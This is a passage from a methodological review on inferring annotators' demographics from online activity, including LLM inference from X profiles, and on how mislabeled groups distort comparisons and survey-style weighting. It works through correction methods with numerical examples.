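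Some models can now collect a person's online activity as well. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only a person's X username and let them look up the account. They compared the answers with a 2018 survey of the owners of 1,384 accounts. Gender was the easiest attribute for both models and politics the hardest. Accuracy exceeded 50% on everything except politics for o3. Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as substantially better than chance, given that every attribute but gender had three or four options.

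But beating chance on age shows little, because one of the four age options ran from 25 to 64 and the median age in the original survey was 33. A program that always chose that option would probably have been right about most people. The gender result may not carry over to Reddit, because the models seem to rely mainly on names and photographs, which most AITA commenters don't provide. Alizadeh and colleagues also created fake X accounts, many of which X suspended, leaving only a name and a picture visible. The models inferred gender about as well for the suspended accounts as for the others.

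### Device logs and cursor movements

People who write nothing still leave logs of the pages they visit, the apps they open and the way they move a cursor. *LogToPersona* (Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could describe a phone's owner from one day of activity, including searches, messages and purchases. Nine models scored between 69 and 77 out of 100 on the complete logs. Removing near-duplicate entries shortened the logs by 61% and hardly changed the scores.

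These scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of correct answers. An age had to match exactly, but a wrong occupation could earn points for being similar in meaning to the right one. The scores also average over sleep schedules, spending habits, personal goals and much else, with no separate figures for age or gender.

The bigger problem is that a language model, Gemma-4 31B, generated each fictional phone owner and then a log to match. The benchmark therefore measures how well one model can recover the attributes that another model used to generate a log. A real 70-year-old might spend the day on the same apps as a teenager, and Alajrami and colleagues acknowledge that real activity may match the phone's owner less closely.

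In *My Mouse, My Rules*, Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021) paid crowd workers to choose a gift from a page of Google results, recorded their cursor movements, and afterwards asked for their age group and gender. Using one short session from each of 1,467 workers, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.71 for telling people aged 18 to 35 from those aged 36 to 66, and 0.65 for gender. These figures are imprecise because they tested the network on only a tenth of the sessions, or about 147 people.

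*Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a review, describes an earlier, more promising study that predicted both gender and age group from typing patterns with an F-score of 0.73. Leiva and colleagues consider the study's results optimistic, partly because data from the same person may have appeared in both the training and the test set. A model can then score well by recognizing individuals while learning little about age or gender. When Leiva and colleagues applied the same type of classifier to their own data, with one session per person, it performed close to chance.

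### Predicting annotators from their annotations

A researcher who runs an annotation task already has the labels and could also record cursor movements and response times. There seems to be little work on whether these reveal annotators' demographics. Leiva and colleagues' participants were the kind of people who do annotation work, but they were shopping during the study. There seems to be no comparable test of response times.

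The closest study is *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali et al., 2024). Its annotators had each rated 20 sentences for toxicity and answered survey questions, such as which forums they used and whether they thought toxic content was a problem. The predictions used only the survey answers. The best were 63% accurate for gender and 47% for race, and those for some attributes were nearly random. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) found that groups of annotators with similar labeling habits differed in their most common demographics, which hints that labels also carry some demographic information.

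Labels alone should reveal little about annotators' gender when men and women label similarly. Suppose again that women judge 75% of AITA's posters NTA and men judge 70% NTA. In a Naive Bayes classifier, each NTA then adds ln(0.75 / 0.70), or 0.069, to the log-odds that the commenter is a woman, and each YTA subtracts ln(0.30 / 0.25), or 0.182. If a woman judges 20 posts and labels 15 of them NTA, as the average woman would, the classifier moves from even odds to log-odds of 0.12, which is only a 53% probability that she is a woman. Labels would reveal much more on a task where the groups disagreed sharply.

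Demographics predicted from annotators' labels would be a poor basis for comparing groups, even if the predictions were accurate. If a researcher classifies lenient commenters as women because they are lenient, the data will show that women are lenient. Predicting from participation and text can cause a milder version of this problem. For example, a predictor that treats comments in r/raisedbynarcissists as evidence about gender may pick out people with strong views on family conflict, which AITA commenters often judge.

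### Which attributes are easiest to predict

The studies use different measures, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Trace | Measure | Gender | Age | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinus and colleagues | Subreddits | AUC | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments | Agreement with readers | 97.8% | 78.3% | not tested |
| Pagan and colleagues | Single X posts | Accuracy (always giving the commonest answer) | 69% (54%) | no gain | 35% (31%) |
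| Leiva and colleagues | Cursor movements | AUC | 0.65 | 0.71 | not tested |

Gender is usually the easiest attribute to predict, except from cursor movements, which age affects more directly because motor control declines as people get older. Part of gender's advantage is an artifact of the studies' design, since they allow only two options. This simplifies the task and guarantees an error for every non-binary person.

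How hard it is to infer people's politics depends heavily on whom researchers include. Lee and colleagues had to distinguish only Democrats from Republicans, but 29% of the people in Pagan and colleagues' survey were independents. It also depends on what people write about. On Debate.org, a debating site that Lee and colleagues also studied, GPT-4o inferred party almost as well from arguments about religion (0.74) as from arguments about politics (0.75), but did worse with sports, music and fashion.

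Income and education are hard to infer for every model researchers have tested on them here. Race is also hard to infer, but overall accuracy hides this. A researcher who used Claude's guesses to check whether Black annotators judge differently would miss five out of six of the Black annotators.

### What counts as the truth

An accuracy figure measures agreement with a record of people's attributes, and those records vary greatly in quality. Pagan, Alizadeh, Leiva and their colleagues used self-reports, which are the best available. Cinus and colleagues used self-disclosures, so their labels include any false statements that the patterns matched.

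Lee and colleagues labeled Debate.org users by the party the users had stated. For Reddit, they chose people whose comments in r/Conservative or r/democrats consistently won approval there, and assumed that these people supported the matching party. GPT-4o's F1 score on non-political text was 0.80 for the Reddit users and 0.69 for the Debate.org users. The two sites differ in many ways, but the Reddit users may also have been easier to classify because the selection favored clear partisans.

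The weakest standard for checking a prediction is another person's impression of the user. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) labeled 263 users' gender from pronouns, first names and selfies, and their race mainly from how they looked. A model can score well on such a test by reproducing the labelers' assumptions, even wrong ones. Staab and colleagues' labels have the same weakness, although the researchers recorded how certain they were.

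Selection by disclosure can also make a predictor look better than it is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which is about identifying people, acknowledges this problem. Its test included users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and it notes that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The same is probably true of predicting attributes. Someone who writes "I (32F)" may also spend more time in communities where gender is a topic, which would make her gender easier to predict from her subreddits. Cinus and colleagues trained some versions of their predictors on people who had not disclosed anything, using participation in selected subreddits as a substitute for a label, but they tested every version only on people who had disclosed their attributes.

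In the earlier example, the researcher found that, among people who disclose their gender, the predictor labeled 75% of women and 30% of men as women. Suppose that among people who don't disclose, whose habits are less distinctive, the rates are 65% and 35%. In a set of 800 such women and 200 such men, the predictor labels 590 people as women. The correction then gives (0.59 − 0.30) / (0.75 − 0.30), or 64% women, when the true share is 80%. The researcher couldn't detect this error from the data, because the predictor would still pass every test on people who disclose.

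Researchers could adapt the surveys of X users by asking Reddit users for their usernames, ages and genders, and then checking the predictor separately on those who had never stated their age or gender in public. People who agree to share a username are also a selected group, but their selection does not depend on having already disclosed these attributes on Reddit.

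## How wrong labels distort comparisons between groups

Researchers can still compare groups using a predictor that mislabels a quarter of annotators, but the raw difference between the imputed groups will usually be wrong. The size and direction of the error depend on which annotators are mislabeled. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more often group A, such as women, condemns the people who post on AITA than group B, such as men.

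Three rates describe the predictor's errors. Sensitivity is the share of group A's true members whom it labels A, and specificity is the share of group B's true members whom it labels B. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a given label who truly belong to that group, so each label has its own PPV. PPV is calculated within the labeled groups, which are the only groups the researcher can see, while sensitivity and specificity are calculated within the true groups.

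### How far a gap shrinks

Assume for now that the error is independent: within each true group, people with wrong labels condemn posters as often as people with right ones. Let a be the rate at which A's true members condemn, and b the rate for B's. The people labeled A are then a mixture of true members, who condemn at rate a, and members of B, who condemn at rate b. The people labeled B are a similar mixture, so

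rate among people labeled A = PPV(A) × a + (1 − PPV(A)) × b

rate among people labeled B = PPV(B) × b + (1 − PPV(B)) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives

observed gap = (a − b) × (PPV(A) + PPV(B) − 1)

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75, slightly better than one would expect from the AUC of 0.80 that Cinus and colleagues reported for gender. If the groups are the same size, both PPVs are also 0.75. The true gap is then multiplied by 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so a gap of 10 percentage points appears as 5.

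The factor is smaller when one group is small, even if the predictor is no worse, because the larger group has more members to mislabel. Suppose 200 of 1,000 annotators belong to A. The predictor labels 150 of them A, along with 200 of the 800 members of B. PPV(A) is then 150/350, or 0.43, and PPV(B) is 600/650, or 0.92. The factor is about 0.35, so the 10-point gap appears as about 3.5 points.

The table shows how large a true 10-point gap would appear.

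| Sensitivity and specificity | A is 50% of the pool | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Even a predictor that is right about 95% of people can hide half of the difference between a small minority and everyone else.

Collecting more judgments from annotators doesn't remove the bias caused by wrong demographic labels. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong center. The paper reanalyzes job advertisements that an accurate classifier had sorted by whether they offered remote work. Most of the uncorrected estimates of how remote work relates to pay fell outside the corrected confidence intervals. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated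 labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) reports that even error rates below 1% can cause substantial bias.

In a plain comparison of two groups with independent error, wrong labels shrink the gap, so a gap that survives must really be larger. Some researchers therefore treat the shrinkage as harmless. Fong and Tyler, in *Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates*, warn against relying on this, and *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) also proves that the bias need not be a simple shrinkage. Once a regression includes other variables, even independent error can exaggerate an effect, as TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) point out in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. If group A's members tend to be younger, for example, part of the gap that the wrong labels hide can reappear as an effect of age.

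### When wrong labels go with different judgments

When labels are inferred from behavioral traces, errors are unlikely to be independent of how people judge. Suppose groups A and B have 400 members each, and everyone gives one verdict. Members of A condemn 40% of the time and members of B 30%. The predictor again mislabels a quarter of each group, but now the mislabeled people judge like the group they are assigned to. The 100 mislabeled members of A condemn at B's average rate of 30%, and the 100 from B condemn at A's average rate of 40%.

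| True group | Label | People | Condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 300 | 130 |
| A | B | 100 | 30 |
| B | A | 100 | 40 |
| B | B | 300 | 80 |

The people labeled A condemn 170 times out of 400, or 42.5%, and the people labeled B 110 times out of 400, or 27.5%. The 10-point gap now appears as 15 points. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV are the same as when the gap appeared as 5 points, so a researcher couldn't distinguish the two cases by the predictor's accuracy.

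When demographics are inferred from online activity, mislabeled annotators are likely to judge like the group they are wrongly placed in, because the activity that determines the label can also reflect the outlook that shapes their judgments. For example, if comments in r/raisedbynarcissists count toward the label "woman," and women are more likely than men to have firm views about controlling parents, the men who are mislabeled are those who judge as women tend to.

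Researchers who study lending also have to infer race, because US law bars lenders from asking applicants' race for most loans other than mortgages. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighborhoods. The rich one has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the bank approves all of them. The poor one has 30 and 70, and the bank rejects all of them. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points. A predictor that labels everyone by their neighborhood's majority group puts every approval in one group and every rejection in the other, so the gap appears to be 100 points. In a second example, the bank favors the disadvantaged group within each neighborhood, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 46.

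Chen and colleagues also tested such labels on about 17 million mortgage applications for which applicants had reported their race. Labels based on neighborhood exaggerated the racial gaps in approval. The exaggeration tended to grow when the researchers labeled only the applicants with the most confident predictions, which suggests that discarding uncertain labels can make a comparison worse. Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

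Dependent error can also hide or reverse a gap. If the group averages in the table stayed the same, but the mislabeled members of A condemned 60 times and the mislabeled members of B only 10, the gap would appear as −15 and B would look like the harsher group. TeBlunthuis and colleagues produced such a reversal in a simulation with a classifier that was right 74% of the time.

They also found dependent error in Perspective, Google's tool for detecting toxic comments. Its labels matched human labels on 92% of comments from news sites, but it was more likely to wrongly label comments toxic if they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. A regression using Perspective's labels showed a small link between toxicity and the number of likes a comment received, but the human labels showed none. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) similarly concludes that accurate predictions don't guarantee valid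 conclusions.

### What each true group receives

So far the researcher has sorted people by label and compared their judgments. Sometimes the researcher instead treats people differently according to their labels, for example by giving some of them more weight or by putting "woman" in a simulated annotator's profile. Let x be what people labeled A receive and y what people labeled B receive. On average,

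true members of A receive sensitivity × x + (1 − sensitivity) × y

true members of B receive (1 − specificity) × x + specificity × y

and the difference between the true groups is

(x − y) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a language model condemns posters 10 percentage points more often when an annotator's profile says group A than when it says group B. If the profile labels are correct for 75% of each group's members (sensitivity and specificity of 0.75), the model will condemn posters only 5 points more often when it answers for true members of A than for true members of B.

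This factor is the same whether A is half of the pool or a twentieth. It also holds without independent error, as long as the treatment depends only on the label. When A is 20% of the pool, a difference in treatment shrinks to 50% of its intended size, while a difference in judgments would shrink to 35%. The factor is also the denominator of the earlier formula for estimating a group's share from the number of labels. When it is close to zero, the labels are little better than guesses and the formula is useless.

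### Correcting with known error rates

Researchers rarely correct their results for wrong labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used machine learning to classify text. Most (85%) reported measures of the classifier's performance, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

The simplest correction is to solve the mixture equations for their two unknowns, a and b, which a researcher can do if the PPVs are known. With two groups, this means dividing the observed gap by the PPV factor, so a gap of 5 points becomes 5 / 0.5 = 10. With more groups, it means inverting the error matrix (a table of how often members of each true group get each label), combined with the groups' sizes. Dias, Motta and Aono (2025), in *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates*, develop a version for regression. It uses the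 true group shares and the probability of each label given each true group, so the researcher doesn't need to know any individual annotator's group.

This method is attractive because researchers can estimate the error rates from other data. Christensen and colleagues describe a study in which researchers inferred the race of charitable donors from their names. The researchers measured their classifier's accuracy on North Carolina's voter records, which include self-reported ethnicity but nothing about donations.

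But the correction works only if labeling errors are independent of annotators' judgments. In the dependent example, it turns the observed gap of 15 points into 15 / 0.5 = 30, even though the true gap is 10. The researcher could not detect this problem from a sample with labels and self-reports but no judgments, because it would not show whether mislabeled people judge differently. Dividing by a small number also magnifies random error. If A is 20% of the pool, the correction nearly triples the margin of error, even if the researcher knows the error rates exactly.

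### Probabilities instead of labels

If a predictor gives someone a 75% chance of belonging to group A, labeling them A discards information. Chen and colleagues suggest counting each person in both groups, weighted by the probabilities. This person's verdict would count 0.75 toward A's average and 0.25 toward B's. In the first neighborhood example, this method gives the correct gap of 40 points.

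It works there because race makes no difference to the bank's decisions within a neighborhood. In general, the weighted estimate of A's rate differs from the true rate by

−E[Cov(belonging to A, condemning | traces)] / P(A)

The covariance is positive if, among people with the same traces, members of A condemn more often than members of B. If this is usually true, the estimate for A is too low, the estimate for B is too high, and the estimated gap between them is too small.

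Inverting the error matrix therefore works if judgments don't depend on the traces among people in the same true group. Weighting by probabilities instead requires that people with the same traces judge alike whatever their true group. This second condition seems at least as doubtful for AITA, since it would fail if women judged differently from men who use the same subreddits. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) makes the equivalent point about racial discrimination, in which race matters even after accounting for everything else.

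The resulting error can be large. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) used surnames and addresses to predict the race of voters in North Carolina, where the voter file also records race. Black and White voters' Democratic registration rates differed by 54.6 percentage points, but weighting voters by their predicted race probabilities gave an estimate of only 24.1. The paper's own method gave 48.5. It assumes that surname is unrelated to party among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. The equivalent on Reddit would be a trace that predicts gender but is otherwise unrelated to how people judge. A first name in a username might qualify, but a history of commenting on family conflicts would not.

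Inaccurate probabilities also cause errors. In *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025) linked US tax records to data on race and found that a common method overstated the probability that non-White people were White. The method therefore understated differences between White and non-White taxpayers in a tax credit for low earners.

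In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used two estimates that can err in opposite directions to test whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record race, audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The first estimate, which weighted taxpayers by their probability of being Black, would be too low if Black taxpayers faced more audits than other people with the same probability. The second, from a regression of audits on that probability, would be too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher probability of being Black faced more audits. The researchers found evidence for both conditions in about 2.5 million tax records matched to self-reported race. The true difference should therefore lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers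 at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

The table applies these methods to the examples with equal groups and a true gap of 10 points. It assumes that everyone labeled A has a 75% probability of belonging to A, and that everyone labeled B has a 25% probability of belonging to A.

| Method | Independent error | Dependent error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without correction | 5 | 15 |
| Inverted error matrix, or regression on the probability | 10 | 30 |
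| Weighting by probabilities | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Every gap compatible with the data | −45 to 55 | −35 to 65 |

When errors are independent, weighting by probabilities does worse than using the labels as they are, because it further mixes groups that the wrong labels have already mixed. When errors are dependent, the true gap lies within a wide range, between 7.5 and 30, as in the tax study.

The last row uses the approach in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). The paper shows that a researcher who has traces and outcomes in one dataset, and traces and true groups in another, can generally only put limits on the gap. In the dependent example, the 400 people labeled A condemn 170 times, and 300 of them truly belong to A. A's members could account for all 170 condemnations or for as few as 70. After the same calculation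 for the people labeled B, we can't even tell which group is harsher. Elzayn and colleagues needed further assumptions because their audit data had this problem.

### Asking some of the annotators

The surest remedy is to obtain self-reports from some of the annotators. Researchers can use this validation sample to compare the true groups directly and see whether mislabeled people judge differently. Fong and Tyler recommend using only the validation sample when the error may be dependent, but this makes the comparison less precise. With 200 annotators from each group and one verdict from each annotator, the 95% margin of error on a 10-point gap is about 9 points either way.

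Several methods use the imputed labels to reduce that margin. In multiple imputation, the researcher fits a model to the validation sample, uses its probabilities to randomly assign everyone else to a group, and measures the gap, then repeats this many times and combines the results. The model must include people's judgments as well as their traces. If it leaves out the judgments, the gap will typically be too small in every repetition, so averaging won't correct it.

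In a simulation, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that multiple imputation and their own method, which models the errors and the outcome together, could both handle dependent error. But the results depend on having the right model. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the 95% intervals from multiple imputation sometimes contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

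Prediction-powered inference instead uses the validation sample to measure the bias of the predictions. Kluger and colleagues study a closely related method called predict-then-debias, which suits cases where the predicted variable is the group:

estimate = imputed gap in the other data + (true gap in the validation sample − imputed gap in the validation sample)

In the dependent example, this gives 15 + (10 − 15) = 10. The method works for any pattern of errors because the researcher measures the bias without having to explain it. Kluger and colleagues tested it on housing data in which 1,500 of 40,000 records were complete. It removed nearly all the bias and was more precise than using the complete records alone.

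The gain in precision depends on how accurate the predictor is. With groups of equal size and labels that are right 75% of the time, even unlimited imputed labels would improve precision only about as much as enlarging the validation sample by a third. That may not be worth the effort for a researcher who can recruit more respondents.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a similar method, design-based supervised learning, for studies in which a model predicts the outcome. In one of their simulations, the predictions were 90% accurate, but uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method replaces each prediction with

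prediction + (R / π) × (true value − prediction)

where R is 1 for people in the validation sample and 0 for everyone else, and π is the probability that the researcher selected that person. For example, suppose a researcher selects one annotator in 100. One of them had a predicted probability of 0.7 of belonging to A and turns out to belong to it. Her corrected value is 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.01, or 30.7. This is absurd as a description of one person, but she stands in for about 100 people, and the errors cancel out on average. The researcher can then use the corrected values in place of probabilities when calculating each group's average judgment.

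The correction from Egami and colleagues requires the researcher to know each person's probability of being selected for validation, which must be above zero. This is easy to arrange when experts label documents, because every selected document can be read. On AITA, a researcher can message people at random but can't control who replies. If the people who reply judge differently from other members of their group, the corrected estimate will reflect that difference. People who have stated their gender in a post are an even worse validation sample, since nobody selected them at random and most commenters have never posted. A researcher should at least send the invitations at random, publish the response rate, and check whether the people who replied had given similar verdicts to those who didn't.

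## Weighting annotators by imputed group

AITA's commenters are probably younger than the public, so a simple count of their verdicts overrepresents young people's views. Survey researchers who get too few older respondents usually correct for this by post-stratification, which means reweighting respondents so that each group's share of the sample matches its share of a target population. Cinus and colleagues mention this as a possible use for Reddit users' inferred demographics. But if the inferred demographics are often wrong, much of the extra weight goes to the wrong people.

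### How post-stratification works

Every member of a group gets the same weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

Suppose older people are half of the target population but only a fifth of the annotators. Each older annotator gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each younger one gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The researcher then takes a weighted average of the judgments.

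Post-stratification assumes that the annotators sampled from each group judge as the rest of that group would. For AITA, this means that a 60-year-old who comments on strangers' quarrels judges them as other 60-year-olds would. If that is false, weighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose 50% of older commenters condemn the secretive millionaire, but only 25% of older people in general would. Among younger people, 35% would, whether or not they use the forum. The correct population figure is 30%, but the unweighted verdicts give 38% and the weighted ones give 42.5%.

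Weighting also requires at least some annotators from every group. It needs reliable population figures for the characteristics it uses, as Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*.

### What happens when the groups are imputed

In the earlier pool of 1,000 annotators, 200 belong to group A. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75, the predictor labels 350 people A, but only 150 of them belong to group A. If half the target population belongs to A, the weights are 0.5 / 0.35 = 1.43 for people labeled A and 0.5 / 0.65 = 0.77 for people labeled B.

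After weighting, the true members of A have a total weight of 150 × 1.43 + 50 × 0.77, or about 253 out of 1,000. Their share has risen only from 20% to about 25%, but a researcher who checks the weighted imputed labels will see 50% for A.

Correcting the estimate of the pool's makeup doesn't solve this. If the researcher uses quantification to find that 20% of the pool belongs to A, and gives people labeled A a weight of 2.5 and people labeled B a weight of 0.625, actual members of A make up only 32% of the weighted pool. Even if the researcher discarded everyone labeled B, that share would reach only 43%, because most of the people labeled A belong to B.

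Weighting also costs precision, since the result depends more on the people with large weights. Survey researchers measure this cost with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

This is about 910 for the weights based on imputed labels and 640 for those based on correct labels. The imputed labels seem to give the better result only because their weights are close to 1 and so change very little.

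### Correcting the groups before combining them

A researcher can estimate how each true group judges and then combine the groups by their population shares, instead of weighting people by their labels. Suppose again that members of A condemn the poster 40% of the time and members of B 30%, so the correct figure for a population that is half A is 35%. If error is independent, people labeled A condemn 34.3% of the time and people labeled B 30.8%. Solving the mixture equations recovers the 40% and 30%, and averaging these gives 35%.

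| Method | True share of A | Expected estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 20% | 32.0% | 1,000 |
| Weights from imputed labels | 25% | 32.5% | 910 |
| Corrected group rates | 50% | 35.0% | 238 |
| Weights from correct labels | 50% | 35.0% | 640 |

The effective sample size in the third row is low because the correction is equivalent to giving each person labeled A a weight of 3.44 and each person labeled B a weight of −0.31. The negative weight subtracts the influence of the members of B whom the predictor mislabeled as A.

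With 1,000 annotators, this correction is hardly worth making, because the corrected and uncorrected estimates are both typically off by about 3 points. The uncorrected estimate varies little but averages 2.5 points too low, while the corrected one is right on average but varies more. With 10,000 annotators, the corrected estimate is typically off by about 1 point and the uncorrected one still by 2.5.

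The correction becomes unstable when the predictor is poor or the group is a small part of the pool. If sensitivity and specificity drop to 0.6, the effective sample size falls to 44, and the estimate of how often A condemns has a margin of error of about 36 points. Even these figures assume that errors are independent and that the error rates are known exactly.

### Reweighting annotators whose groups are known

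Most work on reweighting annotators avoids imputed groups. Eckman and colleagues, for example, simulated their annotators, so they knew each one's group. They started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labeled for offensive language and hate speech. From these labels they simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of annotator, one more likely and one less likely than average to find a tweet offensive.

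They then made the pool unrepresentative by keeping six labels per tweet from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type. The formula gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5, a ratio of 1 to 2, so they included each label from the more sensitive type twice. Most training programs can use duplicated data without modification.

Eckman and colleagues trained a language model on each version of the data to predict whether a tweet was offensive. They compared its predicted probabilities with the share of annotators who had called each tweet offensive. The model trained on the adjusted data matched those shares about as well as the one trained on representative data, while the models trained on unrepresentative data did worse, especially when the two types of annotator differed more. But the adjustment barely affected F1, which depends only on the final yes-or-no answers. For hate speech,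 which was rare in the data, the adjustment brought no clear gain except on tweets that divided annotators fairly evenly.

This test favors the method because the two types differed in a simple way and the researchers never mislabeled anyone. If the labels were right only 75% of the time, the same method would raise the more sensitive type's share of the pool from 33% to 37%, rather than 50%.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used self-reported attributes. Their data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, from a pool of 17,280 annotators who had stated their gender, race, politics and other attributes. Their system lets someone who runs an online community decide whose judgments should count:

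1. The user fills 12 jury seats by specifying characteristics, such as six women and six men.
2. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment, using the comment's text and the annotator's identity and groups.
3. The system randomly draws annotators who match the seats and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median jury's rating.

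Allocating jury seats is a form of weighting, but the user chooses each group's share instead of taking it from a census. A user might give most of the seats to people whom the comments target. When 16 content moderators composed juries, they gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share of the original annotations, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. These juries reversed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions on whether a comment was toxic, and the comments affected were more divisive than the rest.

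Gordon and colleagues predict individuals' ratings because they don't want one voice to represent a whole group. On the five-point toxicity scale, these predictions were off by 0.61 on average. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, and a standard classifier that gave one answer for everyone was off by 0.90. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, point out that this comparison lacks a version given annotators' identities but not their groups. It therefore doesn't show whether the groups improve the predictions, though the system would still need them to fill the jury seats.

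Gordon and colleagues warn that their system reproduces any errors in the recorded group memberships. With the imputed labels from the example above, a jury with six seats for A and six for B would contain, on average, only three true members of A. A predictor that labels people only as men or women could not fill a non-binary seat.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) also avoided imputation, by recruiting people from 22 demographic groups through Prolific, a platform for paid research. The 23,404 participants talked to two chatbots at once and chose the better one. The researchers estimated an overall score for each of 28 models, with adjustments for participants' age, ethnicity and politics, then averaged the adjustments by population share. They used partial pooling, which pulls a group's adjustment toward zero unless the data clearly support a difference.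 This makes estimates for small groups more stable but can understate real differences.

Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For this task, an unrepresentative mix of ages would therefore distort the ranking more than an unrepresentative mix of political groups.

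### Reweighting social media users by imputed groups

In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) tested weighting by imputed attributes on about 6 million Twitter users in 2,041 US counties. They inferred each user's age, gender, income and education from the user's language, then weighted the users to match each county's census figures. They used the weighted language to predict four county statistics: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of people in poor or fair health. These users weren't annotators, but the researchers could compare their predictions with official statistics and surveys.

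Standard weighting often made the predictions worse. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual statistics, averaged over the four tasks.

| Attributes used for weighting | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| All four, by raking | 0.541 |

Raking matches the sample to the population on one attribute, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. It is useful when researchers know, for example, how many people in a county are over 65 and how many have degrees, but not how many people over 65 have degrees.

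Giorgi and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to errors in the imputed attributes. Their age predictor had performed well in earlier tests, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and self-reported age. But as with many statistical models, its predictions tended to fall too close to the average of its training data. The median predicted age in a typical county was 22, although survey data suggested that the median Twitter user was about 29. The predictor therefore classified too few users as older, and those few received very large weights.

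The other cause was small samples. Some counties had only about 100 users, whom the researchers divided into as many as 11 age groups. If 20% of a county's adults are over 65 but only one of its 100 users is inferred to be, that user gets a weight of 20. The effective sample size falls to about 22, and the county's estimate depends heavily on one person who may not be over 65.

Giorgi and colleagues developed three remedies. They stretched the predicted ages and incomes to match national survey findings about Twitter users, merged neighboring groups until each had enough members, and smoothed the sample shares by adding a few imaginary users in the same proportions as the population. With ten imaginary users, the weight of 20 in the example falls to about 7. Stretching alone raised the result for age from 0.487 to 0.587, which was still worse than not weighting. The best combination reached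 0.677, but it weighted users only by income. The researchers chose its settings using results on these same four tasks, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

Other studies have had more success with imputed groups. Giorgi and colleagues cite work by Aron Culotta in which reweighting users by predicted gender and race improved predictions of 20 out of 27 health-related variables, though only in the 100 most populous counties, where small samples are less of a problem. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) inferred users' age and gender in 32 languages and reports more accurate population estimates for European regions after correcting for who uses social media. Estimating how many people live in a region requires knowing how likely each group is to use the platform, but estimating what they think also requires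 that the platform's users think like everyone else in their group.

### Weighting by rating behavior

Researchers can also group annotators by how they judge, without inferring demographics. The largest example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X originally published notes that a large enough majority rated helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) describes X's switch in February 2022 to a "bridging" algorithm, which favors notes that people who usually disagree with each other both find helpful.

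The basic model predicts each rating, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

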